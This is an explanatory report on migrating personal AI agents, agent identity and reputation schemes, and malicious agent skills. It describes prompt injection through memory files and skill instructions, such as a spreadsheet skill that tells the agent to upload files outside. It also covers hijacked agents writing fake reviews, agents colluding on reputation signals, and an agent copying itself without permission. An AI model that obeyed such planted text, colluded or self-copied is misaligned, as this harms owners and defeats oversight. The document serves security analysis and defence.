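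*Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Sander and Tschudin, 1998) proposes a way for a host to run a function it cannot read. The agent's owner encrypts the function, the host applies the encrypted function to its own input, and only the owner can decrypt the result.

A simple example shows how a host can do a calculation for an agent's owner without learning the owner's data or the result. Suppose the owner wants to multiply the host's number by 7 without revealing the 7. The owner picks a secret number, 1,001, and sends 7 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,012. The host multiplies this by its own number, 12, and returns 60,144. The owner divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 84, which is 7 × 12. The host has seen neither the 7 nor the 84. This disguise would be easy to break, and finding a strong one that worked for any program was much harder. Even a perfect disguise would not stop a host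 from refusing to run the agent, or from running it repeatedly on different inputs to work out what it does.

*Cryptographic security for mobile code* found that encrypted functions have a more basic limit. They work only when the agent's owner alone learns the result. A shopping agent has to tell the shop hosting it whether it will buy, so its security depends on trusting someone else at least a little. Other researchers had proposed putting tamper-proof hardware in every host. The paper instead proposed an independent third party that helps with the computation and needs only minimal trust.

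Today's agents are exposed in much the same way. An OpenClaw agent's persona, memory and skills are plain text, so the operator of a rented server could read them or add a line to the memory file that the agent would later treat as its own note. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the host can't reach the weights, but the host relays everything the agent and the model send each other. Encrypted functions are little help because the harness has to assemble readable text for the model and carry out its actions where the host can see them. Trusted hardware is more promising against a dishonest server operator, although the model's maker would still receive the text. For now, the owner's main protections are to choose a trustworthy host and to leave only limited, easily cancelled keys on it.

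The danger to the host now comes mainly from imported files, such as a skill with a malicious script or a memory entry that contains a prompt injection. The old defence of confinement still applies. According to Nous Research, Hermes can run commands in a container, on a separate machine, or directly on the owner's machine, which gives no isolation. A container receives only the secrets that the owner lists.

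### Testing whether the memory still works

OpenClaw recommends checking after a move that the program is running, the messaging channels are connected, old conversations appear and the workspace files are present. These checks would reveal a missing file, but not whether an agent that has all its notes can use them well.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested whether an agent's memory still works after a change of model. They wrote 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into memory, either as free-form notes or as records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

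| Memory format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-format records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed-format records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The fixed-format records survived the change of model almost perfectly. With notes, Qwen lost 13 percentage points when it inherited Llama's, but Llama gained 10 when it inherited Qwen's. The average effect across both directions was close to zero, and the planned test did not find an average loss of more than five points. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the errors with notes to the writing stage. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence, while Llama's kept only 64.5 percent. An agent that moves from a weaker model to a stronger one may therefore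 still lack the evidence that the weaker model left out of its notes.

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes. Rewriting them without the original history never brought a model back to 90 percent of the score it got from its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that mark in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit every time.

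They found a less obvious failure in memories that agents search by comparing vectors. Converting the whole memory to vectors from a better model raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 percent, but converting only half raised it to just 47.5 percent. Mixing old and new vectors triggered no error because they were the same length.

Goyal and Ray tested small models on artificial histories, and they designed the fixed format to suit the facts they asked about. A frontier model would probably write better notes. Still, the memory files of OpenClaw and Hermes are much closer to free-form notes than to fixed records, and Nous Research does not list past conversations among the things its OpenClaw importer transfers. Owners therefore have good reason to keep an encrypted copy of the old conversation history for a while after a move, though it contains private information and they must eventually delete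 it. Asking the agent a dozen questions with known answers before and after the move is an easy way to check whether it has lost information.

### Keeping one copy in charge

Moving an agent's files means copying them, so after the transfer there are two agents with the same name and memories. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, a proposal from September 2026, sets out rules for deciding which one is the continuing agent. It treats the agent as *P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*), where *I* is its recorded identity, *M* is its private memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", which includes its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness, the host and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent can all be replaced.

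Under the proposal, a pure move leaves the versions of *I* and *B* unchanged, while *M* may grow but must continue from its recorded past. If the owner also edits the agent's code or persona, someone with the authority to do so must approve that change separately. Two copies running at once are replicas, and unless they are coordinated, only one may act as the agent's continuation. A copy that someone else governs independently is a new agent descended from the old one. By this standard, many ordinary imports are not pure moves. For example, an OpenClaw agent that loses its AGENTS.md file when it moves to Hermes has lost part of its body, *B*.

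The proposal numbers each period of control, because the two copies have matching files and comparing them can't show which copy is in charge. Before a move, the old copy stops accepting work and locks itself, and only then saves a checkpoint. The new copy checks the files, connects its own accounts and loads the memory. Once it passes its tests, it takes a higher number than any the agent has used. Parts of the system that check the number reject messages with an old one. If the move fails, the owner can unlock the old copy only after confirming that the new one is not running. Once the new copy is active, the old one has to stay locked, even if its computer comes back online.

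The proposal's software, Enoch, did this reliably in a small trial. An agent started a simple sum in Codex, continued it in another system, Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. Across the whole series, all 14 installations that had handed over control would not run afterwards. When the researchers killed a process partway through another test, Enoch recovered the task and rejected a late reply from the earlier attempt. A person operated the Muse side throughout, and the tasks were too simple to show whether the agent would behave the same after a move.

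This kind of lock only stops programs that obey it. Slack and Telegram do not check Enoch's numbers, so a backup copy started on another machine with working credentials can keep posting as the agent. The paper acknowledges that stopping such a copy requires the outside service to reject it, typically because the owner has cancelled its credentials. An agent that copied itself without permission would be no more likely to obey the lock than the backup copy.

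Existing import tools offer weaker versions of these protections. Hermes pauses the routines it imports from Grok Bot so that they do not run twice. After a move from OpenClaw, a cleanup command renames the old folder to prevent confusion but does not cancel any keys. Hermes can also keep importing changes from Claude Code, Codex or Cursor after the first import, without asking each time. If someone later alters a skill in the old installation, the altered version replaces the imported one. Continued importing is convenient for a programmer who uses both tools, but an owner who has finished moving should turn it off.

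### Marta's move, done more carefully

When her computer failed in June, Marta, the choir organiser, hurriedly imported everything, including the keys. With another day or two, she could have recovered the OpenClaw folder from the old disk and gone through it item by item.

| Item | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and memory | Notes may contain passwords or advice planted by others | Read through them, then import |
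| Operating instructions | The importer skips AGENTS.md by default | Name a folder for it and check that Hermes loads it |
| Nine skills, seven from the registry and two self-written | Bundled scripts will run on a new machine | Import them and run commands in a container |
| The skill from the forum post | It follows a web page that a stranger can change | Leave it behind |
| Pre-approved commands | They were safe for a different machine | Start with an empty list |
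| API keys, email login and card | The old computer still has working copies | Issue new ones and cancel the old |
| Scheduled jobs | They may run on both machines, or on neither | Recreate them last |
| Old conversations | They are private but useful for repairing memory | Keep an encrypted copy until the end of the season |

Because the old computer is broken, Marta can't use it to shut down the old agent or lock the folder. If a repair shop gets the computer running again in July, OpenClaw may start up, read the same email asking for hotel rooms in October, and book them a second time. Changing the email login and cancelling the old card would help, because the agent could then neither read the request nor pay for the rooms.

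Before she connects the new card, she asks the new agent which singers need step-free rooms and which hotel overcharged the choir in May. She then has it prepare a booking and stop before payment. If it names the wrong singers, she can find the right names in the old conversations and correct the memory file.

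## Establishing who an arriving agent is and who answers for it

When Marta's agent returns to a hotel marketplace after its move, it connects from an unfamiliar server with a new login and card. A thief who had copied the agent's files might look much the same. The marketplace needs to know whether the visitor is an agent, whether it is the same one that came before, whom it acts for, what that person has allowed it to do, and how it has behaved elsewhere.

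Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. An agent can act for a known person and still exceed the permissions that person gave it, and an agent with valid permissions can have a long record of cheating. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise separate trust in an agent's identity and declared abilities from trust in its permissions, and treat accountability as a further problem.

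### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself. Anyone can copy the text, and an address at a cloud company shows little about who is renting the server. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026) describe the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

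The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. It can then allow, slow down or block requests signed under that address. The provider can replace the key without losing the agent's history, because the website records that history under the address, not the key.

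A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider with a bad record can also drop its address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

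The signature covers at least the website's name, the address of the keys and a period of validity, which Meunier and Major recommend keeping to 24 hours. Someone who intercepts a signature that covers only these could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. Providers can reduce this risk by also signing the page and the type of request.

Web Bot Auth therefore lets a website recognise a returning agent, provided the agent wants to be recognised. It is much weaker at telling agents from people, because an unsigned visitor could be either. When a company signs for all its customers' agents with one key, the website learns only which company's service is calling, and cannot tell Marta's agent from her neighbour's.

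Some large companies already use the protocol. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser in *The age of agents* as the first outside products it would classify as "signed agents". Google's *Changelog* dates the company's instructions for website owners to 4 May 2026, and *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial with some of the agents Google hosts. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, an IETF working group adopted the draft in September 2026, but it is not yet a published standard.

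### Credentials and delegated authority

To learn whom an agent acts for, a platform needs a statement from someone it trusts. Two World Wide Web Consortium standards provide a format for this. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder typically controls with a cryptographic key rather than through a company account. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. Marta's bank, for example, could sign a credential stating that her agent's identifier belongs to a customer whose passport the bank has checked. The agent would show the marketplace this credential and prove that it holds the identifier's key, and the marketplace would check the bank's signature.

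Keys get lost and stolen, and some kinds of DID can't be kept when the key changes. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) uses a remedy called pre-rotation, taken from an earlier system. An operator who creates an agent's identity also publishes a hash of the next key they intend to use. Someone who steals the current key can't switch the identity to their own key, because it wouldn't match the hash.

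A credential that names Marta doesn't show the marketplace what she has allowed. Larsen and Moghaddam handle permissions with signed delegations that agents can narrow but not widen when they pass them on. Each delegation lists what the recipient may do and when the permission expires, and it can also list the services it applies to. To check a request, the service follows the chain back to the operator and confirms that nobody added a capability, extended the expiry or passed on a delegation addressed to someone else.

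Suppose Marta lets her agent search, book and pay until 31 December. The agent gives a helper agent permission to search until Friday. If the helper tries to pay, the marketplace refuses, because payment isn't in its delegation. If the helper writes a new delegation that includes payment and gives it to another agent, the marketplace rejects that delegation too, because the helper cannot pass on a permission it doesn't have.

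Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge a gap in the design. An empty list of services means "no restriction", and the check compares only neighbouring links in the chain. If Marta limits her agent to three hotel websites, but the agent leaves the list empty when it delegates to the helper, the helper can use any website or let another agent do so. Capabilities such as paying are safer because the list of capabilities must have at least one entry. A stricter check could compare each link with all the earlier ones.

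The prototype is fast enough, verifying a chain of four delegations in 0.062 milliseconds without contacting anyone. But it is still a research prototype that its designers tested mainly on their own machines, and it would be of little use to Marta until the websites she books from accepted its format.

The systems in everyday use are more centralised. Larsen and Moghaddam describe OAuth, in which a central login service issues access tokens, as the standard way to authorise agents. Payment companies have their own schemes. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for customers of two banks. A cardholder authorises an agent to make purchases, and the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made them. This is easier in a card network because everyone in it has already accepted the same company's rules.

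### Public registries and ratings

For strangers with no such company in common, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite). An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file about it. A reputation registry stores ratings from clients, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as the result of re-running a job. ERC-8004 is still a proposed standard, but its identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026.

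An agent's number only partly establishes that it is the same agent over time. In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each number is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings belong to the number, so a buyer could acquire an agent's reputation along with it. According to the same version, the registry can link a file to an agent but can't guarantee that the abilities advertised in the file work or are harmless.

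*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found about 173,000 agents in the registries on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file with at least one working contact point. The validation registry was not running on any of the three. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October, but given the earlier findings, that figure is probably a poor guide to how many agents are in use.

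The ratings were no more reliable. Clients can enter a score out of 100, a yes or no, or an agent's revenue in dollars, and a simple average mixes them. At least 98 percent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

One extreme rating can also move an agent's average to any target *t*. If the agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the rating needed is (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Capping ratings at 100 would only make an attacker submit more of them. An agent with ten ratings averaging 84 would need six perfect scores to reach 90. The median agent had so few ratings that it needed just one, which cost about a quarter of a cent on Base.

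In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones to gain trust. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged groups of reviewers whose first money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

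Some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent, for instance if a company set up and funded accounts for its customers. But even if only half of the flags are correct, an agent that chose suppliers by these averages would often be relying on manufactured ratings.

Other groups are building registries with many operators. MIT's Project NANDA is developing one in which several institutions would list agents and record signals such as accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues point out that agents report these signals about one another, so they could collude to distort them, and that no operator would be responsible for the resulting score.

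| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request comes from a holder of a key published at this address | IETF draft, already in use at Cloudflare and on trial at Google |
| DIDs and verifiable credentials | The issuer vouches for this identifier | Mature standards, but no widely trusted issuer for agents |
| OAuth and card-network schemes | A provider the parties share has authorised the agent | In everyday use, within each provider's reach |
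| Delegations that narrow | Each party passed on no more than it had, with the gap described above | Prototype in NostrAgent |
| ERC-8004 | This number exists and has these ratings | Proposed standard; identity and reputation registries running |
| NANDA | Other agents have reported on this one | Under development |

### Why many agents arrive with nothing to show

Let's Encrypt, an automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections, became nearly universal because it was free and required almost no work. Reid and colleagues note that no comparable service issues credentials to agents. They think no single party has the standing or the funding to create one, and they suggest that a standards body could do it with government money.

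An issuer for agents would also have a harder job than Let's Encrypt, which only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web domain, something software can do in seconds. Confirming that an agent acts for a particular person means checking who that person is, which takes documents or an existing relationship, such as the one Marta has with her bank.

Companies that run agent platforms can give credentials to their own agents, but they have no incentive to do so for agents they don't control. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home therefore has no obvious place to get one. Marta could publish a key on the choir's website and sign requests with it, but the marketplace would learn only that each visit was linked to the same website. She could also issue her agent a credential herself, but the marketplace would have only her word that its claims were true.

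Agents that do have credentials often can't take them elsewhere. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, describe the agent identity systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as proprietary. They studied Agentverse, a blockchain-based platform with more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026, and consider it an open question whether an agent created there could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's cloud. An owner whose agent had earned two years of good ratings on one platform would have to rebuild its reputation after moving, which discourages the owner from leaving.

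### Forty endorsers and four complaints

Suppose Marta's agent finds an unfamiliar booking agent that offers cheap rooms for groups. The booking agent's operator has registered 40 false identities, and each has given it the top rating of 100. Four real customers who booked rooms that didn't exist have given it the lowest rating, 0.

If the registry counts every identity, the average is 4,000 divided by 44, or 90.9, which is above the threshold of 90 that Xiong and colleagues used for a trusted agent. At the median fees they measured, the 40 ratings would have cost the operator about 11 cents on Base or $2.20 on Ethereum.

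Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a verified principal, so that a registry can detect when many endorsers are the same person. The 40 identities then count as one vote. If the registry also identifies the voter as the booking agent's own operator, it drops the vote.

| Method of counting | Ratings of 100 | Ratings of 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per identity | 40 | 4 | 90.9 |
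| One vote per verified principal | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| One vote per verified principal, excluding the agent's own | 0 | 4 | 0 |

This works only if the customers have credentials too. If three of the four customers run their agents at home and cannot prove who they are, a registry that ignores unverified ratings would discard most of the real complaints along with the fake ones.

A determined operator can also get around verification. It could pay 40 real people for good reviews, as dishonest sellers do on shopping sites, or take over other people's agents, for instance through prompt injection, and have them write the reviews. Each hijacked agent would have a different, genuine and verified principal. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces already do.

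NostrAgent discourages fake endorsers by charging 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin) for each identity. It also gives an endorsement less weight the more steps separate the endorser from someone the client already trusts. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, five fake identities still reached a trust score of 0.48 out of 1 for 5,000 satoshis, so the researchers claim only that the system deters Sybil attacks, not that it prevents them. The system allows only positive endorsements, to keep people from attacking others with false complaints, so Marta's agent would never learn about the four missing hotel rooms.

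Zhang and colleagues limit how much money agents can lose instead of counting reviewers. In AgentValve, each link between two agents limits how much money one trusts the other with, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if a chain of links with enough unused trust connects the two. The payment uses up part of each limit along the chain until the buyer reports how the job went. A good or neutral report restores the trust, and a bad one removes it permanently. If two honest agents trust a dishonest one with $10 each, and no other links lead to it, honest agents can have at most $20 in total at risk at any time, however many false identities the dishonest agent creates behind it.

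In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within this limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. AgentValve needs no proof of identity, which appeals to people who worry about identity checks. But someone must choose the first agents that everybody trusts, and an honest newcomer has to pay one of them for an initial link. A forum also can't use it to check whether 40 enthusiastic posts come from 40 different people.

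### Verified people and anonymous speech

The strongest defence against invented endorsers is proof of personhood, a system in which each person can get only one basic credential. Websites approximate it today by asking for identity documents, phone numbers or bank cards. Reid and colleagues point out that getting a phone number or card itself requires an identity check, so one person can't easily collect many.

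Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued for a much broader system in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026. He wants every agent to have a permanent, unique identifier, like an American's Social Security number, and thinks human users will need unique identifiers too. He argues that when an agent contacts a business or orders a product, everyone involved should be able to see whom it belongs to, and that the law should require this in many cases.

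Ball is mainly concerned with self-sovereign agents, which pay their own running costs and answer to nobody, and he considers their arrival inevitable. He proposes giving them their own identifiers, letting lawful ones trade freely, and blacklisting criminal ones and freezing their assets. He opposes banning them all, because a ban would leave crime as their only way to earn money. But by default he would bar them from buying property or operating machinery such as bulldozers.

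He is undecided whether each running agent should have its own identifier or whether identifiers should be tied to the underlying model. Under the second option, enough crimes by agents running on one model would get all self-sovereign agents on that model blacklisted. He hopes this would give AI systems that help to build their successors a reason to make them well behaved. But none of the mechanisms above reliably shows which model an agent runs on, so a criminal agent could claim to be running on a different one.

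A system that can trace every agent to a person could also be used to trace people. Ball therefore wants it to preserve anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts. He would let a website check that an account belongs to a human without learning which one. But he thinks people should have to identify themselves for activities such as renting large amounts of computing power or ordering synthetic DNA.

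Ball's two principles conflict when a person speaks through an agent. Suppose someone has an agent post criticism of their government on a forum. If the forum treats the post as human speech, the person may remain anonymous, but if it treats the post as an agent using a web service, it should be able to see whose agent it is. On Moltbook, where people choose the topics and models write the text, most posts mix human speech with agent activity.

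Anonymous credentials are a partial solution. They let a person prove a single fact from a signed document, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* applies the idea to ERC-8004, where an agent's number, payment account and optional DID can combine into one traceable profile. An owner could use such a credential to prove to a forum that one real person is behind an agent, without giving a name. The forum could then ban an agent that cheats, but if nobody could link the credential to its holder, the victims would have no one to pursue. If the issuer kept that link, a government could demand it or a hacker could steal it.

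Larsen and Moghaddam want the people who run agents to be able to create an agent's identity without asking anyone, change its keys and permissions at will, and move it from one server to another. No company could then lock these operators in or shut them out. They use Nostr, a network of many interchangeable servers that pass on signed messages but cannot forge them.

This independence has drawbacks. Because the servers do not coordinate, dishonest ones could show different versions of an agent's record to different people without anyone noticing. Endorsements are public, and an observer could use them to reconstruct who deals with whom, so controlling an identity does not make it private. The operator's key shows that the same party is behind an agent each time, but not who that party is.

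Their design and Ball's proposal are closer than they seem, because an operator could create its own identifier and then have a bank or public authority vouch for it when necessary. The harder dispute is over which activities should require that backing. It seems reasonable for a platform to ask for stronger credentials as the possible harm grows. An agent reading a public page needs none, and one posting on a forum might need only a stable key or an anonymous proof that a person stands behind it. A platform can reasonably ask an agent that spends money to show whose money it is and how much it may spend. But people without passports or bank accounts would find even that last requirement difficult to meet, and they will be shut out of more services as the requirement spreads.

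The marketplace could ask Marta's agent for a credential naming her and a signed spending limit. The agent could have supplied the same credential and limit in March, before it changed harness and installed ten skills. The marketplace could use the credential to find out whom to contact if a booking went wrong, but not to learn anything about the skill from the forum or the web page that the agent might be visiting for instructions every morning.

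## Checking a skill before an agent installs it

Marta's credential gives the marketplace no information about her agent's skills, so somebody else has to check them, ideally before the agent installs them. A registry can do this for all its users, or an owner can do it for one agent. Checking a skill is harder than checking an ordinary program because a skill is both software that runs and text that the agent follows.

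### Text that works like software

A skill's scripts run with the agent's privileges. On a personal computer, a script can often read, change or delete whatever the owner can. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that its publisher presented as a calculator, but whose script gave a stranger remote control of the computer.

A skill's instructions can do as much damage as malicious code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets that ends by telling the agent to upload the file to an outside address to validate it. If the agent can already upload files, the skill can leak the owner's accounts without containing any code.

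*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the skill format itself. A skill consists of instructions to the agent, so a malicious one does not stand out as it would in an email. The owner approves a skill once, and that approval covers whatever the skill does later. A skill may list the tools it uses, but the standard does not require harnesses to enforce the list.

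ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, were much safer in these respects. A plugin ran on its provider's server, could perform only the operations in its published description, and had to pass a review before it reached the plugin store. But only programmers could write plugins, plugins could not describe long procedures, and few people used them. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. There are so many skills partly because anyone who can write clear English can write one.

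*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what an owner approves and what the skill then does. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this gap with a skill for making GIF animations. Once the user had approved it, the skill could download and run ransomware without asking again.

How dangerous a skill is also depends on where the agent runs. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation too, but a registry's operators cannot know whether a user has turned it on.

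### How many skills are harmful

Estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from about one in 600 to nearly half. Even two early studies with the same lead author, Yi Liu, differ widely. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two catalogues, removed duplicates, very short skills and other unsuitable entries, and reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of the remaining 31,132. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same catalogues and confirmed 157, or 0.16 percent, as malicious.

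The two studies counted different things. In the December study, "vulnerability" covers deliberate theft, careless code, and patterns that could be dangerous even if nobody means harm. A skill that doesn't specify which version of a software library it needs can count as vulnerable. Only 5.2 percent of the skills had patterns severe enough to suggest malicious intent, and the researchers did not run the skills to see whether they did anything harmful.

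In the follow-up, researchers used pattern-matching rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each one in an isolated container for up to a minute, with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and judged 157 to be malicious, all of which the registries later removed. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills and a minute may be too short to catch some malicious behavior.

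Later studies vary just as much. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) counted the warning labels that ClawHub displays. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries with an automated detector and checked every result by hand. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked only for honest authors' mistakes. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored malicious intent separately from how much harm a skill could do.

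| Date | Registry | Sample | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected December 2025 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 31,132 | Automated analysis without running the skills | 26.1% vulnerable, 5.2% with high-severity patterns | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| Collected January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Automated analysis, sandbox run of suspicious skills, human review | 4.4% flagged, 0.16% confirmed malicious | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
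| Published March 2026 | Seven registries | About 150,000 | Automated detector, human review | 620 flagged, 400 confirmed malicious (0.27%) | *MalSkills* |
| Collected to 18 March 2026 | ClawHub | 26,502 | Tally of the platform's own labels | Over 30% labelled suspicious or malicious | Hu and colleagues |
| Collected March 2026, published November | ClawHub | 48,682 | Automated analysis, human review, tests on a sample | 315 with a confirmed exploitable flaw in the author's own code (0.6%) | Li, Guo and colleagues |
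| Scanned July–August 2026 | ClawHub, skillsmp.com | 6,309 | Language model reads the files, then a sandbox run | 5.4% judged malicious or suspicious, 49% risky | Pandey and colleagues |
| Published November 2026 | ClawHub | 84,560 | Tally of one scanner's advice | 45.8% "do not install" | Yang and colleagues |

The high figures mostly count skills that a program flagged or that could do harm. Pandey and colleagues call a skill risky if it could do serious damage in the wrong circumstances, whatever its author intended. They found 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure and no sign of malice. To check whether they had missed any malicious skills, they read in full 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts and found none.

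Flagged flaws in a skill's software libraries are often harmless in practice. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 49.6 percent of skills whose libraries they could identify relied on a version with a publicly known flaw, but text supplied by the agent could reach the flawed function in only 3.0 percent of those skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but much more dangerous, and the researchers could exploit 21 of the 22 they reproduced in a sandbox.

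They also gave a live agent 200 flagged skills and planted harmful instructions in the material it was reading. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5 percent of cases, but the command reached the skill's flaw in only 5.0 percent. In almost all the other cases where the command ran, the agent's command line ran it before the skill started, so repairing the skill would not have helped.

Even human reviewers disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear. Some cases depend on policy, such as tools for attacking computer systems, which professional security testers also use. These tools made up about a third of the skills with any sign of threat in Pandey and colleagues' sample.

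### The ClawHavoc campaign

Confirmed malicious skills were a much larger share of ClawHub in early 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry, with help from an OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They had ordinary names such as youtube-summarize-pro, and their instructions told users to first install a program the skill supposedly needed. That program was Atomic Stealer, which is Mac malware. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, it stole browser logins, stored passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

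Koi (2026) raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, while the malicious share had fallen from 11.9 to 7.7 percent. Other reports give a count of 1,184, which is consistent with Koi's. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) explains that the security company Antiy reached 1,184 by counting packages in the registry's historical repository. A public archive of ClawHub keeps skills that the site has removed, so a count from the archive can exceed any count of the live site.

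Many of these packages were probably near-copies. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. Two accounts had published 81 percent of them. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, which left 193 skills, and judged 148 of those malicious. If Antiy's packages contain a similar share of copies, they amount to a few hundred distinct skills.

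A large number of skills also doesn't necessarily mean a large number of victims. Li, Wu and colleagues mention a later campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 and stole login keys from programmers' computers.

### Who published it and what it asks for

An owner can start by checking whether the publisher is who they seem to be. More than half of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed came from one party that imitated well-known brands. Anyone installing a skill for Spotify or DocuSign could avoid imitations by following a link from the company's own website.

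Popularity is much less useful. On skillsmp.com, Pandey and colleagues found signs of threat in 5.8 percent of the least popular group of skills they sampled and 6.6 percent of the most popular. On ClawHub the rate fell from 4.6 to 2.0 percent as downloads rose, which is only slightly reassuring. Hu and colleagues report that many of the publishers with the most flagged skills are legitimate companies, whose skills attract warnings because they run code or connect to other services.

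The next step is to check which permissions the skill declares. Unlike a phone app's permission list, the allowed-tools line in a skill's header only approves the listed tools in advance. In at least one major harness, all other tools remain available. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any permissions, and 59 percent of those declared less than their files could do. Phone app developers tend to request too many permissions because the phone blocks whatever they leave out, but a skill loses no access when its developer declares too few.

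Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, tries to make a skill's declarations meaningful by checking them against its code. It ranks access to each resource, from lowest to highest, as none, read, write or admin. For a resource *r*, let *D*(*r*) be the access the skill declares, *A*(*r*) the access it uses when it runs, and *U*(*r*) an upper limit that the tool works out from the code without running it. The method guarantees that *A*(*r*) ≤ *U*(*r*). The skill passes if *U*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource. In that case *A*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*), so the skill never uses more access than it declared.

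Suppose a refund skill declares that it reads email and sends web requests. If its script could also write to the owner's files, then *U* for files is "write" and *D* is "none", so the skill fails. But a skill that stays within its declaration can still be malicious. Without that file access, this one could pass and then send the choir's email to a thief, because it has permission to read the email and use the network. The guarantee also covers only what the model describes, and it is hard to see how it could cover an English sentence that leads the agent to misuse its own tools.

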